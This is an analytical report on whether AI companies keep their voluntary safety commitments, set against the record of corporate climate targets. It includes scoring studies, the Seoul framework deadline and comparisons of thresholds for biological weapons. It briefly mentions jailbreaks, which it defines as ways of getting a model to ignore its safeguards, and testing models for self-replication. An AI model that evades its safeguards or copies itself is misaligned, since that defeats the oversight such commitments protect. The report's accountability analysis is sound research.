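A few writers have compared AI directly with climate, and their main difficulty is usually that AI lacks a common unit of measurement. Dan Firger, who advises on climate finance, argues in ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors* that investors can reuse much of what they learned from climate. He concedes that AI has "no equivalent of greenhouse gas emissions" for them to organise around.

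Risk is hard to measure partly because it concerns things that might happen, so someone has to estimate how likely each bad outcome is and how bad it would be. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares companies' disclosure of AI risks today with climate disclosure before there was a common reporting framework. It points out that many AI risks have never materialised, so their likelihood can't be estimated from past frequency. Incidents that have happened are a poor guide to future harm because AI is changing so fast.

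In one study, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if the world carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. To measure these outcomes in a common unit, people would have to agree on how to weigh deaths against financial losses. The estimates also concern AI as a whole. To check a company's promise, an outsider would need to know the risk from that company's models, which is even harder to estimate.

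The unit for greenhouse gases also involves some judgment. Methane breaks down much faster than carbon dioxide, so it counts for far more over 20 years than over 100, and somebody had to choose the period. Once they had, chemists could measure how much heat each gas traps, but nobody has a comparable measurement for a language model.

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes computing power as the unit for tradable permits. Data centres already meter and bill for it, so an outsider could verify it much as inspectors measure emissions at a smokestack. A regulator would cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs and issue permits for it. Developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of computing.

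Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm", which creates a problem for the permits. To decide how many fewer permits a careful developer needs, an evaluator would have to measure how much safer its model is, which nobody knows how to do. The perplexity limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed have a similar weakness, since perplexity doesn't measure a model's safeguards. Christoph's main evidence that a unit helps is the European Union's carbon market, where covered emissions have fallen by about 47%. Participation in that market is legally required, and regulators tightened its cap, so it doesn't show that voluntary pledges work once they have a good unit.

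### A quiet year proves little

Emissions do the damage directly, so a company that fails to cut them has already done some of the harm it promised to prevent, and the failure appears in its figures if it counts honestly. By contrast, a careless AI developer that ran the 1 in 20 yearly risk of catastrophe described earlier would be more likely than not to go 13 years without one, which is longer than most emissions targets last.

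Even a catastrophe wouldn't prove that a developer had broken its commitment. The developer could have kept its yearly risk down to the 1 in 1,000 it promised and been unlucky. Near misses and smaller incidents are more informative because there are more of them, but a company that has just replaced its models can't assume that last year's incidents will help much in predicting this year's.

Most safety commitments are about conduct because an outsider with enough access can find out whether a company ran its tests, even if nobody can measure the risk that remains. Some commitments cover both conduct and results. In the Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, signatories promise processes to monitor whether their safeguards are adequate and to identify more "as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". A reviewer could confirm that a company has these processes far more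 easily than that its risks remain below the thresholds.

Scores for AI companies are less like emissions figures than they can appear. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI 83% for its White House commitments, the highest score of the sixteen companies. The score reflects what OpenAI had publicly disclosed about its conduct. It doesn't show that OpenAI had removed 83% of the risk, or that it was safer than a company with a lower score.

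### How solid are the climate numbers?

The emissions figures a company reports are often estimates, especially for Scope 3, where the company depends on data from suppliers and customers it doesn't control.

One common shortcut, the spend method, estimates emissions by multiplying what a company spends on a material by an average emissions figure per dollar. If a carmaker spends $10 million on steel and the average is 1 kilogram per dollar, it reports 10,000 tonnes. If it then switches to cleaner steel that costs 20% more, its reported emissions rise to 12,000 tonnes even though its actual emissions have fallen. Day and colleagues point out that under this method a company can lower its reported emissions only by spending less. It could adopt a better method, but it would then have to recalculate its past emissions, often without the data to do so.

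A company's reported emissions can change when the calculation method changes, even if its actual emissions stay the same. When the emission factors for transport and distribution changed, so did eBay's Scope 3 trend. According to Jones, the company had to choose between keeping its figures comparable with earlier years and using the updated assumptions.

Even emissions from purchased electricity can be calculated in two ways. A location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local power grid, while a market-based figure accounts for the company's renewable power contracts and any certificates it has bought. Between 2021 and 2025, the median location-based figure for S&P 500 companies fell by about 39%, and the median market-based figure by about 59%. Nvidia and T-Mobile both reported zero market-based emissions in 2025 despite substantial location-based ones. Neither method is wrong,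 but a reader who sees only "zero" could easily conclude that these companies' power came entirely from clean sources. The SBTi's new standard uses the location-based figure for Scope 2 emissions targets, although companies can choose a target for their share of low-carbon electricity instead.

Offsets raise a similar problem. A company buys an offset when it pays someone else to avoid or remove emissions, for instance by planting trees, and subtracts the result from its own total. Hans and Mooldijk confirm that the SBTi doesn't let companies meet their targets with offsets, under either the old standard or the new one. Many other pledges are less clear about this. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) warns that the ambiguity blurs the line between cutting emissions and trying to compensate for them. It also warns that land-based removals can be reversed (a forest that burns down releases its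 carbon again).

Even targets approved by the SBTi can differ greatly. In May 2025 the SBTi validated the fast-fashion company Shein's targets for 2030 and 2050. NewClimate Institute, the climate research group that published Hans and Mooldijk's review, objected in an op-ed that October that the 2030 target would let Shein more than double its emissions from their 2021 level. H&M, which also has validated targets, backed its pledge of a 56% cut by 2030 with a promise to use only renewable electricity across its supply chain. Shein had made that promise only for its own operations, although 95% of its emissions came from its value chain.

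A company can meet a target for cutting emissions and still emit twice as much as it did before a period of rapid growth, if the base year comes after that growth. Suppose a company's emissions rise from 10 million tonnes in 2021 to 28 million in 2023, and it then promises a 25% cut from the 2023 level. It could meet that target while emitting 21 million tonnes, more than twice its 2021 emissions. Under the new standard, companies use the most recent year with comprehensive data as their base, so a company that has just grown quickly will start from the higher figure.

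### What became of the 2020 targets?

Jiang and colleagues used data from CDP, which collects climate disclosures from companies, to study long-term emissions targets that ended in 2020 and covered most of a company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions. On average, the targets required a cut of about 24%. Of the 1,041 companies, 633 (61%) achieved their targets, 88 (9%) failed, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets before the outcome was known.

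Some companies drop an old target because they have replaced it with a more ambitious one. The Finnish airline Finnair is one ambiguous case. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair did not mention its 2020 target in that year's financial statements, but that it had by then set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

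But companies would probably have missed many of the disappeared targets. Jiang and colleagues used disclosed emissions to check the companies that had promised to cut total emissions and then stopped reporting on the target, and found that 63% would have missed it. If the same share held for all 320 companies, about 200 of them missed their targets without reporting it, more than twice as many as openly failed. The pandemic is unlikely to explain much of this, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

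These companies benefited from announcing their targets but faced almost no consequences for missing them. Their media sentiment and environmental ratings improved when they announced the targets. The media later reported only 3 of the 88 failures, and all 3 companies had admitted the failure in their sustainability reports. The study found that failure had no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals.

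Shares in two of the three companies in the news, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, did fall by around 6% and 4% relative to what the researchers would have expected. Two cases prove very little, but they suggest an incentive to stay quiet, because these companies were among the few that had been honest. The same could easily happen in AI. When Anthropic disclosed its late evaluations, it gave critics something to quote, which a company that said nothing would have avoided.

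These results probably make the record look better than it was. The companies reported their own progress, and the study left out Scope 3 emissions, where the numbers are weakest. It also excluded companies that had stopped reporting to CDP. Companies with 2020 targets also already performed better environmentally than others in the database.

More recent targets aren't obviously doing better. Jones calculates how many S&P 500 companies with a target reported flat or rising emissions between 2021 and 2025:

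- 58% of those with a Scope 1 target;
- 40% of those with a Scope 2 target;
- 62% of those with a Scope 3 target.

This doesn't prove that the companies will miss their targets, because many of the targets run until 2030 or later and some companies will have made their cuts before 2021. Still, only 24% of sustainability executives in one poll were confident about most of their goals. Outside assurance doesn't ensure that companies meet their targets either. About 7 in 10 S&P 500 companies had an independent provider review their Scope 1 and 2 data in 2024, but a company with accurate figures can still be far behind.

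Emissions targets and AI safety commitments are most alike in that the company usually chooses what to promise, supplies most of the evidence and gets the credit on the day of the announcement. A better unit doesn't change any of that. But because emissions have a unit, three academics could work out, years later, which of the silent companies had missed their targets. If an AI developer quietly dropped a promise to keep risk acceptably low, nobody could do the equivalent calculation.

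### Climate targets that look more like safety commitments

Total emissions can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with a company's efforts, so Day and colleagues propose adding "transition-specific alignment targets", which measure whether a company is making the particular changes its industry needs. A carmaker might set targets for the share of its sales that are electric, the electricity those cars use per kilometre, the shares of its steel and its aluminium that come from near-zero-emission producers, and the emissions from making its batteries. Day and colleagues estimate that these five indicators would cover over 95% of an average carmaker's Scope 3 emissions. Similar lists would cover about 85% for a large fashion company and around two thirds for technology and food companies.

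Targets like these are closer to promises about conduct, because a carmaker has much more control over which steel it buys than over its total emissions, just as an AI developer has more control over its testing than over the risk that remains. But NewClimate Institute expects that patchy data and differences between companies in the same industry will make it difficult to set truly comparable targets. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as "near-zero emission steel", much as AI developers would have to agree on what counts as red-teaming.

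But climate commitments of this kind have two advantages over AI safety commitments. First, engineers can estimate how many tonnes of emissions a company saves by selling an electric car instead of a petrol one, whereas nobody can say how much an extra week of red-teaming reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Second, Day and colleagues want established companies to keep their emissions targets alongside the new ones, because a company could make every recommended change and still grow so much that its emissions rose. Total emissions serve as a check on whether the changes are working, and AI safety commitments have no equivalent total.

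The SBTi has only partly adopted the idea, since its new standard offers transition targets as one of several options for Scope 3. Hans and Mooldijk worry that with so many options, companies in the same industry will have validated targets that outsiders can't compare. Climate pledges would then be more like AI safety commitments, where each developer sets its own thresholds.

Under the new standard, companies also pursue their targets on a "best-efforts basis", which according to Watson means they should use "all available levers" to cut emissions and deal with any obstacles. This is reasonable, since a company can't build a clean power grid by itself. But a checker now has to judge whether a company that missed its target could have done more, just as someone checking OpenAI's commitments has to judge whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Unlike the AI checker, the climate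 checker at least knows how many tonnes the company missed by.

AI developers could get some of this benefit by making numerical commitments about their conduct. If a developer promised outside testers 20 working days with every finished model and gave them 12, anyone who knew the dates could calculate the shortfall and see whether it shrank the following year. They would still need another way to judge whether 20 days was enough.

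## Have the companies kept their promises, as far as outsiders can tell?

Companies have kept many of their promises to publish something, although several missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework. Most of their other promises concern what they do internally, and outsiders usually can't tell whether they kept those. The most thorough attempt to find out is Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments, but it too relies on what the companies chose to publish.

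### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. For example, they split the promise to protect model weights into three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. They judged each of the 16 signatories on all 30 indicators, making 480 judgements in total.

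The researchers counted only what the companies had themselves disclosed by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two of them scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%. The whole team then discussed the rest. They describe the 76% as substantial agreement, although two people answering at random would agree about half the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

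| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce and probably Adobe |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

These scores come from the version in the October 2025 conference proceedings. That version lists Adobe at 36.7%, but its averages for the September signatories and for all 16 companies can be reproduced only if Adobe's score is 50%. The overall average is 53.3% in the results section and 54% in the abstract. Wang and colleagues gave 52% in an earlier version.

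Model-weight security had the lowest average, at 17%. The results section gives 22.9%, but that can't be right. Eleven companies scored zero and three satisfied two of the three indicators, leaving Amazon and Google. For the average to be 22.9%, those two would have needed five out of a possible six between them, so one would have satisfied all three indicators, and the paper says no company did.

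The top six companies were the six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The two comparisons largely overlap, because the July signatories were the six Forum members plus Inflection.

### What the scores mean

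As with model weights, a zero on any indicator means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, not that the company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment, on reports about new models, required companies to publish such evidence.

A zero comes much closer to showing a breach under the sixth commitment than under some others, because the missing document is what the company promised. OpenAI, the top scorer, missed two indicators under this commitment, one for reporting its model's limitations and one for reporting the uses the model suits. Eight companies scored zero on rewards for people who find flaws, and those zeros are also informative. As Wang and colleagues point out, companies have a natural reason to advertise these rewards, since a secret one won't attract many reports.

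High scores can also be misleading. The commitment on watermarks and similar tools had the highest average, at 92%, but many companies got full marks because they don't make audio or image models. The eight companies that do averaged 84%. A company with no such models could get credit for four indicators this way, as many as Apple satisfied in total.

The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only seven got the further point for a forum that actually shares information about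 risks.

The July and September texts differ in scope, which makes the scores even harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues scored every company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, whichever text it had signed. That was a sensible way to treat companies alike, but a July signatory whose flagship had never led the industry could argue that its promises didn't cover that model.

The paper makes three recommendations for future commitments:

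- They should be precise about the goal and about what evidence would show that a company had reached it.
- They should suit the companies that sign them, so that a firm that hardly develops models doesn't have to promise to guard model weights.
- They should let the public verify them, for example through a report six months later on what each company did for each commitment.

Such a report could also clarify whether companies had changed anything because of their promises. Many may not have needed to change anything to keep them. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* notes that the companies were probably already working on many of the areas covered.

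### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments allow a cleaner test, because the signatories' frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

An early version of METR's list of frameworks shows roughly which ones were in place at the deadline. It is undated, but was probably compiled between February 2025, when Nvidia joined the signatories, and April, when OpenAI replaced the framework listed there. METR's later list shows which frameworks were in place at the end of the year.

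| Of the 20 signatories | Around the deadline | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished framework | 10 | 12 |
| Draft only | 1 (xAI) | 0 |
| Unclear whether the document counts | 2 (IBM, Samsung) | 2 (IBM, Samsung) |
| No framework | 7 | 6 |

The change came from Nvidia, which published a framework after the deadline, and xAI, which finished its draft. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (November 2025) counts eight of the twenty as failing to honour the commitment, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as failures.

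Some of these companies have a better excuse than others. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu signed in May 2024, almost nine months before the summit. Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.AI signed only three days before it, so it would be harsh to criticize them much for missing that date. But MiniMax and 01.AI still had no framework at the end of the year.

More recent evidence covers only a few of the companies that had fallen behind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. It finds that Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework almost 16 months after the deadline, and it recommends that Mistral publish a full one.

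Still, the deadline may have led several companies to publish their frameworks sooner, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't need it. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks, over half of them in 2025.

Publishing a framework doesn't necessarily fulfil the whole promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced nine days after the deadline that ten of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every component. Only six of the sixteen lacked a framework or draft on METR's list, so at least four of the ten must have published one that the group found incomplete. The group also thought every company's risk thresholds were vague.

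The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) reports that Anthropic and xAI had "substantially implemented" their safety frameworks, but it bases this on the companies' own survey answers. It describes OpenAI's implementation as in progress and the extent of Google DeepMind's and Meta's as unclear.

xAI's answer shows why "implemented" may not mean much. In the 2026 index, the institute found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. xAI may have answered the earlier survey honestly all the same, since a company can fully implement a policy that requires very little of it.

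### What companies said when asked

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, tried asking the companies directly. Its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) is mainly about a different pledge, the AI Elections Accord. In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms made eight commitments under the accord to combat deceptive AI content about elections.

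The signatories had three chances to report their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website that September and an email from the Brennan Center in December. About 85% gave Warner some information, but fewer than half provided a website update, and only 12 companies answered the Brennan Center. This is a poor result for companies that had pledged to be transparent with the public. Across all three, companies addressed an average of 66% of the commitments.

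In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center rated each commitment as met, partly met or not met. It took the companies at their word, so the ratings reflect what companies reported, which may differ from what they did. Of the "not met" ratings, 65.5% arose because a company hadn't submitted any report.

Google received two different ratings for the same promise to educate the public. It received "met" for its letter to Warner, which mentioned election information panels and €25 million for media literacy, but only "partly met" for a vaguer sentence on the accord's website. The Brennan Center used each company's best rating in its combined table, which seems fair, but a company that did the same work and described it badly would have been rated lower.

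In its emails, the Brennan Center also asked the White House signatories about their earlier commitments. Amazon (2025) replied with some useful detail, including that it puts invisible watermarks in the images and videos its models generate. On security, though, it wrote mostly about protecting customers' data and didn't say how it was keeping its promise to protect its model weights.

Google went through the commitments one by one. On model weights, it cited its own security framework and a new industry coalition, but it didn't mention an insider-threat programme or limits on staff access. As evidence that it shared information with companies and governments, it listed its signing of the Seoul commitments, which were themselves new promises.

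After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 White House signatories whether they would stick to the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position hadn't changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI pointed to two posts in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulated Trump and stressed the importance of America's lead in AI.

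These answers are a poor guide to the evidence of what companies did. Inflection and Scale AI each scored 37% in Wang and colleagues' study, while Anthropic scored 80% and Microsoft 73%. Reaffirming a commitment takes almost no effort, and a company might decline to comment for reasons unrelated to its safety work.

### Three disputed cases

The White House commitments list a model's ability to copy itself among the dangers to test for. A year after the companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported a complaint by independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to run such tests. Meta replied that it didn't test specifically for self-replication but did assess its models' ability to carry out cyber operations on their own, which could be considered a precursor.

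Meta concedes the fact but disputes how much it matters. If a model does very badly at autonomous cyber operations, that is some evidence that it couldn't spread copies of itself to other people's computers. But if it does well, the test doesn't show whether it could, which is what Meta had promised to examine. Meta's strongest defence may be that its models weren't more powerful than the industry frontier and so fell outside the July text, though Transformer doesn't report Meta making that argument. Wang and colleagues later found public evidence of testing for all the listed dangers only at OpenAI and Anthropic.

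The companies promised to reward outsiders who find flaws in their AI systems. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that OpenAI's bug bounty programme excluded problems with its models, which he counted as a failure to keep the commitment. Programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important concerns such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. But he thought a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies", because the commitment's wording is so vague.

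Google told the Brennan Center that it had expanded its reward programmes to find vulnerabilities in its AI systems and was working with outside researchers. That could be true even if the programmes still excluded jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for bounties, one of which required the programme to cover AI systems. OpenAI may have broadened its programme after Stein-Perlman's criticism, or Wang and colleagues may have applied a looser standard. Either way, the commitment's wording allows careful readers to reach opposite conclusions about the same programme.

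**Did IBM publish a framework?** METR doesn't count IBM's summary of its governance practices as a safety framework for severe risks. But *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a survey of the field, lists an IBM document called *Trustworthy AI at Scale: IBM's AI Safety and Governance Framework* among its sources.

IBM may disagree about which risks deserve attention. In its statement to FedScoop, it objected to burdening American companies with "discussions of existential risk that aren't grounded in science or reality". That position is coherent, but under the Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, IBM agreed to a framework focused on severe risks, with thresholds for when they become intolerable. If METR's description is accurate, IBM's summary doesn't meet those terms, whatever its title.

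### Kept, broken or impossible to tell

| Verdict | Kind of promise | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Publishing a document or joining a body | Twelve Seoul signatories published frameworks, one of them late; all 16 White House signatories reported their models' capabilities; OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, as it had said it would |
| Broken | Publishing by a deadline, or following a process when the company admits a lapse | Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu missed the Seoul deadline; Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late |
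| Impossible to tell | Following a process in private, acting at a threshold the company judges for itself, or keeping risk below some level | Protecting model weights; red-teaming thoroughly; keeping risks below the Seoul thresholds |

In the "broken" row, Anthropic's lapse is less clear-cut than Mistral's missing framework, because Anthropic called its own definition of the testing interval ambiguous. A few promises are missing from the table because companies changed them before they came due. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

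Anyone can notice a missing document, but a skipped or rushed test usually comes to light only if someone inside the company talks. The table therefore doesn't show that companies are worse at publishing documents than at testing models. A company with no known lapses might have an excellent record or just be more secretive.

Even when an insider talks, a commitment's wording can make it impossible to tell whether the company kept it. Transformer cites a Washington Post report in which an OpenAI whistleblower said the company had squeezed the tests of its GPT-4o model into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. That would be a bad way to run safety tests, but it wouldn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the White House commitments set no minimum length for testing.

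Outsiders also can't check whether companies have kept their promise to share information about dangerous abilities. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had "successfully shared" such information, but didn't specify which companies had shared it or what kinds of incident it covered. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement how much information the members shared or how often.

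The Forum has a good reason to keep the contents private, since a list of exploitable flaws would help attackers. But it could publish how many reports each member has contributed in each of the three categories. Outsiders couldn't judge how useful the reports were, but they could tell whether a company had shared any.

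## Can one company's commitments be compared with another's?

Companies' commitments are hard to compare directly because they usually promise different things. Several groups have tried to solve this by scoring every company on the same scale. The groups roughly agree on which companies are ahead, but their scores depend heavily on what they measured and how much weight they gave each measure.

### Three thresholds for biological weapons

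Nearly every safety framework covers biological weapons, so one would most expect the companies' promises to match on this topic. The table compares how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe a model that could help relatively weak attackers. The baseline is what those attackers could do without the model.

Anthropic's column comes from its July 2026 policy. OpenAI's comes from its April 2025 framework, which it was rewriting in August 2026. Google DeepMind's first three entries use METR's quotations from version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, and the last comes from version 3.1 (2026).

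| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Significant help to create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Help that adds expected harm "at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios, which also cover radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
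| Baseline | None stated | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| What follows | Maintain or improve current protections, such as filters on dangerous requests and security controls | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before outside release | Before outside release, reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level; protect the weights to a recommended level or another it judges adequate |

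OpenAI's threshold looks the easiest to reach. Suppose a model could teach a chemistry graduate to make a known chemical weapon but couldn't help them use it. The model would probably cross OpenAI's threshold, which only requires help with creating the weapon. Anthropic's threshold also requires help with deployment, so Anthropic could argue that the model hadn't reached it. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much extra harm to expect, and could reasonably decide either way.

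The baselines also matter. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, so a new model can cross the threshold even if it is no more helpful than chatbots already on the market. Google DeepMind also leaves other chatbots out of its baseline, but it considers them when deciding what to do. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if publicly available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Two equally dangerous Google models could therefore need different safeguards, depending on what competitors had already released.

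Anthropic and OpenAI each have a higher threshold for novel weapons. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it could replace one of the world's few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team, perhaps with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, would otherwise need to recruit. The weapon must be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and the model's effect is judged against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out every step of making a biological weapon, new or already regulated, without human intervention.

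The two companies' planned responses differ more than the thresholds do. OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet its Critical standard. Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to share policy recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats. GovAI explains that Anthropic commits to maintaining these protections whatever its competitors do. The much stronger measures Anthropic describes, such as security that could stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, are only recommendations for the whole industry.

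Under the companies' written policies, the same model could stop development at OpenAI and lead Anthropic to widen its filters. This doesn't necessarily make OpenAI stricter, because OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard, and its competitor clause might let it relax its requirements.

Companies can use the same label for different levels of risk. Microsoft rates a model "Critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled person building and using a known weapon, while OpenAI rates a model that enables a novice to create a known threat only "High". If Microsoft announced a Critical model and OpenAI a High one, a reader might wrongly assume Microsoft's was more dangerous.

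Matching thresholds wouldn't make the commitments comparable either, because companies could still test for them differently. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's framework contains hardly anything about its evaluations, so readers have to look for them in the system cards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the latest version an improvement but finds that it still depends on the company's internal judgment.

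### What the frameworks have in common

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks published by December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
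| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that tries to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere has the fewest, with four.

The companies agree less about which dangers to cover. Eleven of the twelve frameworks mention chemical or biological weapons, but only six cover AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind and Nvidia include manipulation. Cohere is more concerned with harms such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks and most of the others don't, so it is hard to tell whose threshold is lower.

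METR doesn't grade the frameworks, so it doesn't distinguish strong promises from weak ones. A company can include an element while promising very little about it. All twelve frameworks contain something on accountability, for example, but when Stelling and colleagues examined the same twelve companies, seven scored zero for involving internal auditors.

### Three scoring schemes

The table summarises the two schemes that GovAI and the non-profit SaferAI built for safety frameworks, along with the broader index from the Future of Life Institute.

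| | Alaga and colleagues (GovAI) | Stelling and colleagues (SaferAI) | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | Whether a framework would work and whether the company will follow it | What a framework commits the company to | Safety practices as a whole, including frameworks |
| Size | 7 criteria, 21 indicators | 12 companies, 65 criteria | 9 companies, 37 indicators |
| Who scores | Whoever applies the rubric | The researchers | Seven outside experts |
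| Sources | Depends on the method; auditors would see confidential records | Published frameworks | Public evidence and a company survey |
| Weights | All criteria count alike | Set by the researchers | Each expert decides within a domain; the six domains count equally |
| Highest | No company graded | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Lowest | No company graded | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

GovAI's rubric is the most ambitious of the three because it covers much more than a framework's text. Two criteria concern effectiveness: whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and whether it allows for uncertainty. Three concern adherence: how hard the commitments are to meet, how likely the company is to comply, and whether the staff responsible have enough power. The last two are transparency and outside scrutiny. Graders mark the framework on each criterion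 from A, where any further improvement would be marginal, to F, where almost every part needs work.

Alaga and colleagues published only a sample table with grades for five unnamed frameworks. They suggest that graders could use a survey, an audit or a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts grade the frameworks, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then revise their grades. Alaga and colleagues warn that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders may struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart.

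Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI replaced such broad criteria with much narrower ones. They drew 65 criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored 12 companies on each. One criterion is whether a company has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% on it, and the median score was zero.

The median overall score was only 18%, but the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice in managing risk. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best existing promise on every criterion. The ceiling was only 54%, but that is still far higher than Anthropic's score, which suggests that many companies could improve a good deal by adopting promises that another company has already made.

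The broadest scheme is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. Its six domains are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping far more capable AI under control), governance, and information sharing. Five of the nine companies it covers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai) answered the institute's 35-question survey.

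Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The results were:

- Anthropic: 2.66 (C+)
- OpenAI: 2.28 (C)
- Google DeepMind: 2.01 (C)
- Meta: 1.32 (D+)
- Z.ai: 0.88 (D-)
- Alibaba Cloud: 0.87 (D-)
- xAI: 0.65 (F)
- DeepSeek: 0.47 (F)
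- Mistral: 0.33 (F)

The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table of results but a C+ in the text. The C fits the institute's other grades, since a C+ starts at 2.3 and OpenAI scored 0.02 below that. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) also reports a C. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. Because such small differences can change a letter grade, the numerical scores are a better guide, although even they suggest more precision than a handful of expert opinions can support.

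### Why the results differ

Anthropic got 34% from SaferAI's team, 80% from Wang and colleagues for the White House commitments and a C+ from the Future of Life Institute. These results are compatible because each assessment measured something different. SaferAI's team scored the wording of Anthropic's framework against demanding standards from other industries. Wang and colleagues checked whether the company had disclosed any evidence of doing what it promised in 2023. The institute's reviewers graded wording, disclosure and conduct together.

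The companies' ranking is more consistent than their scores. The table covers the five companies that have published a framework and appear in the latest index.

| | Elements found by METR (of 9) | Wang and colleagues | Index, frameworks domain | Index, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 80% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 9 | 83% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 77% (all of Google) | C | C |
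| Meta | 9 | 67% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 6 | Not a signatory | D | F |

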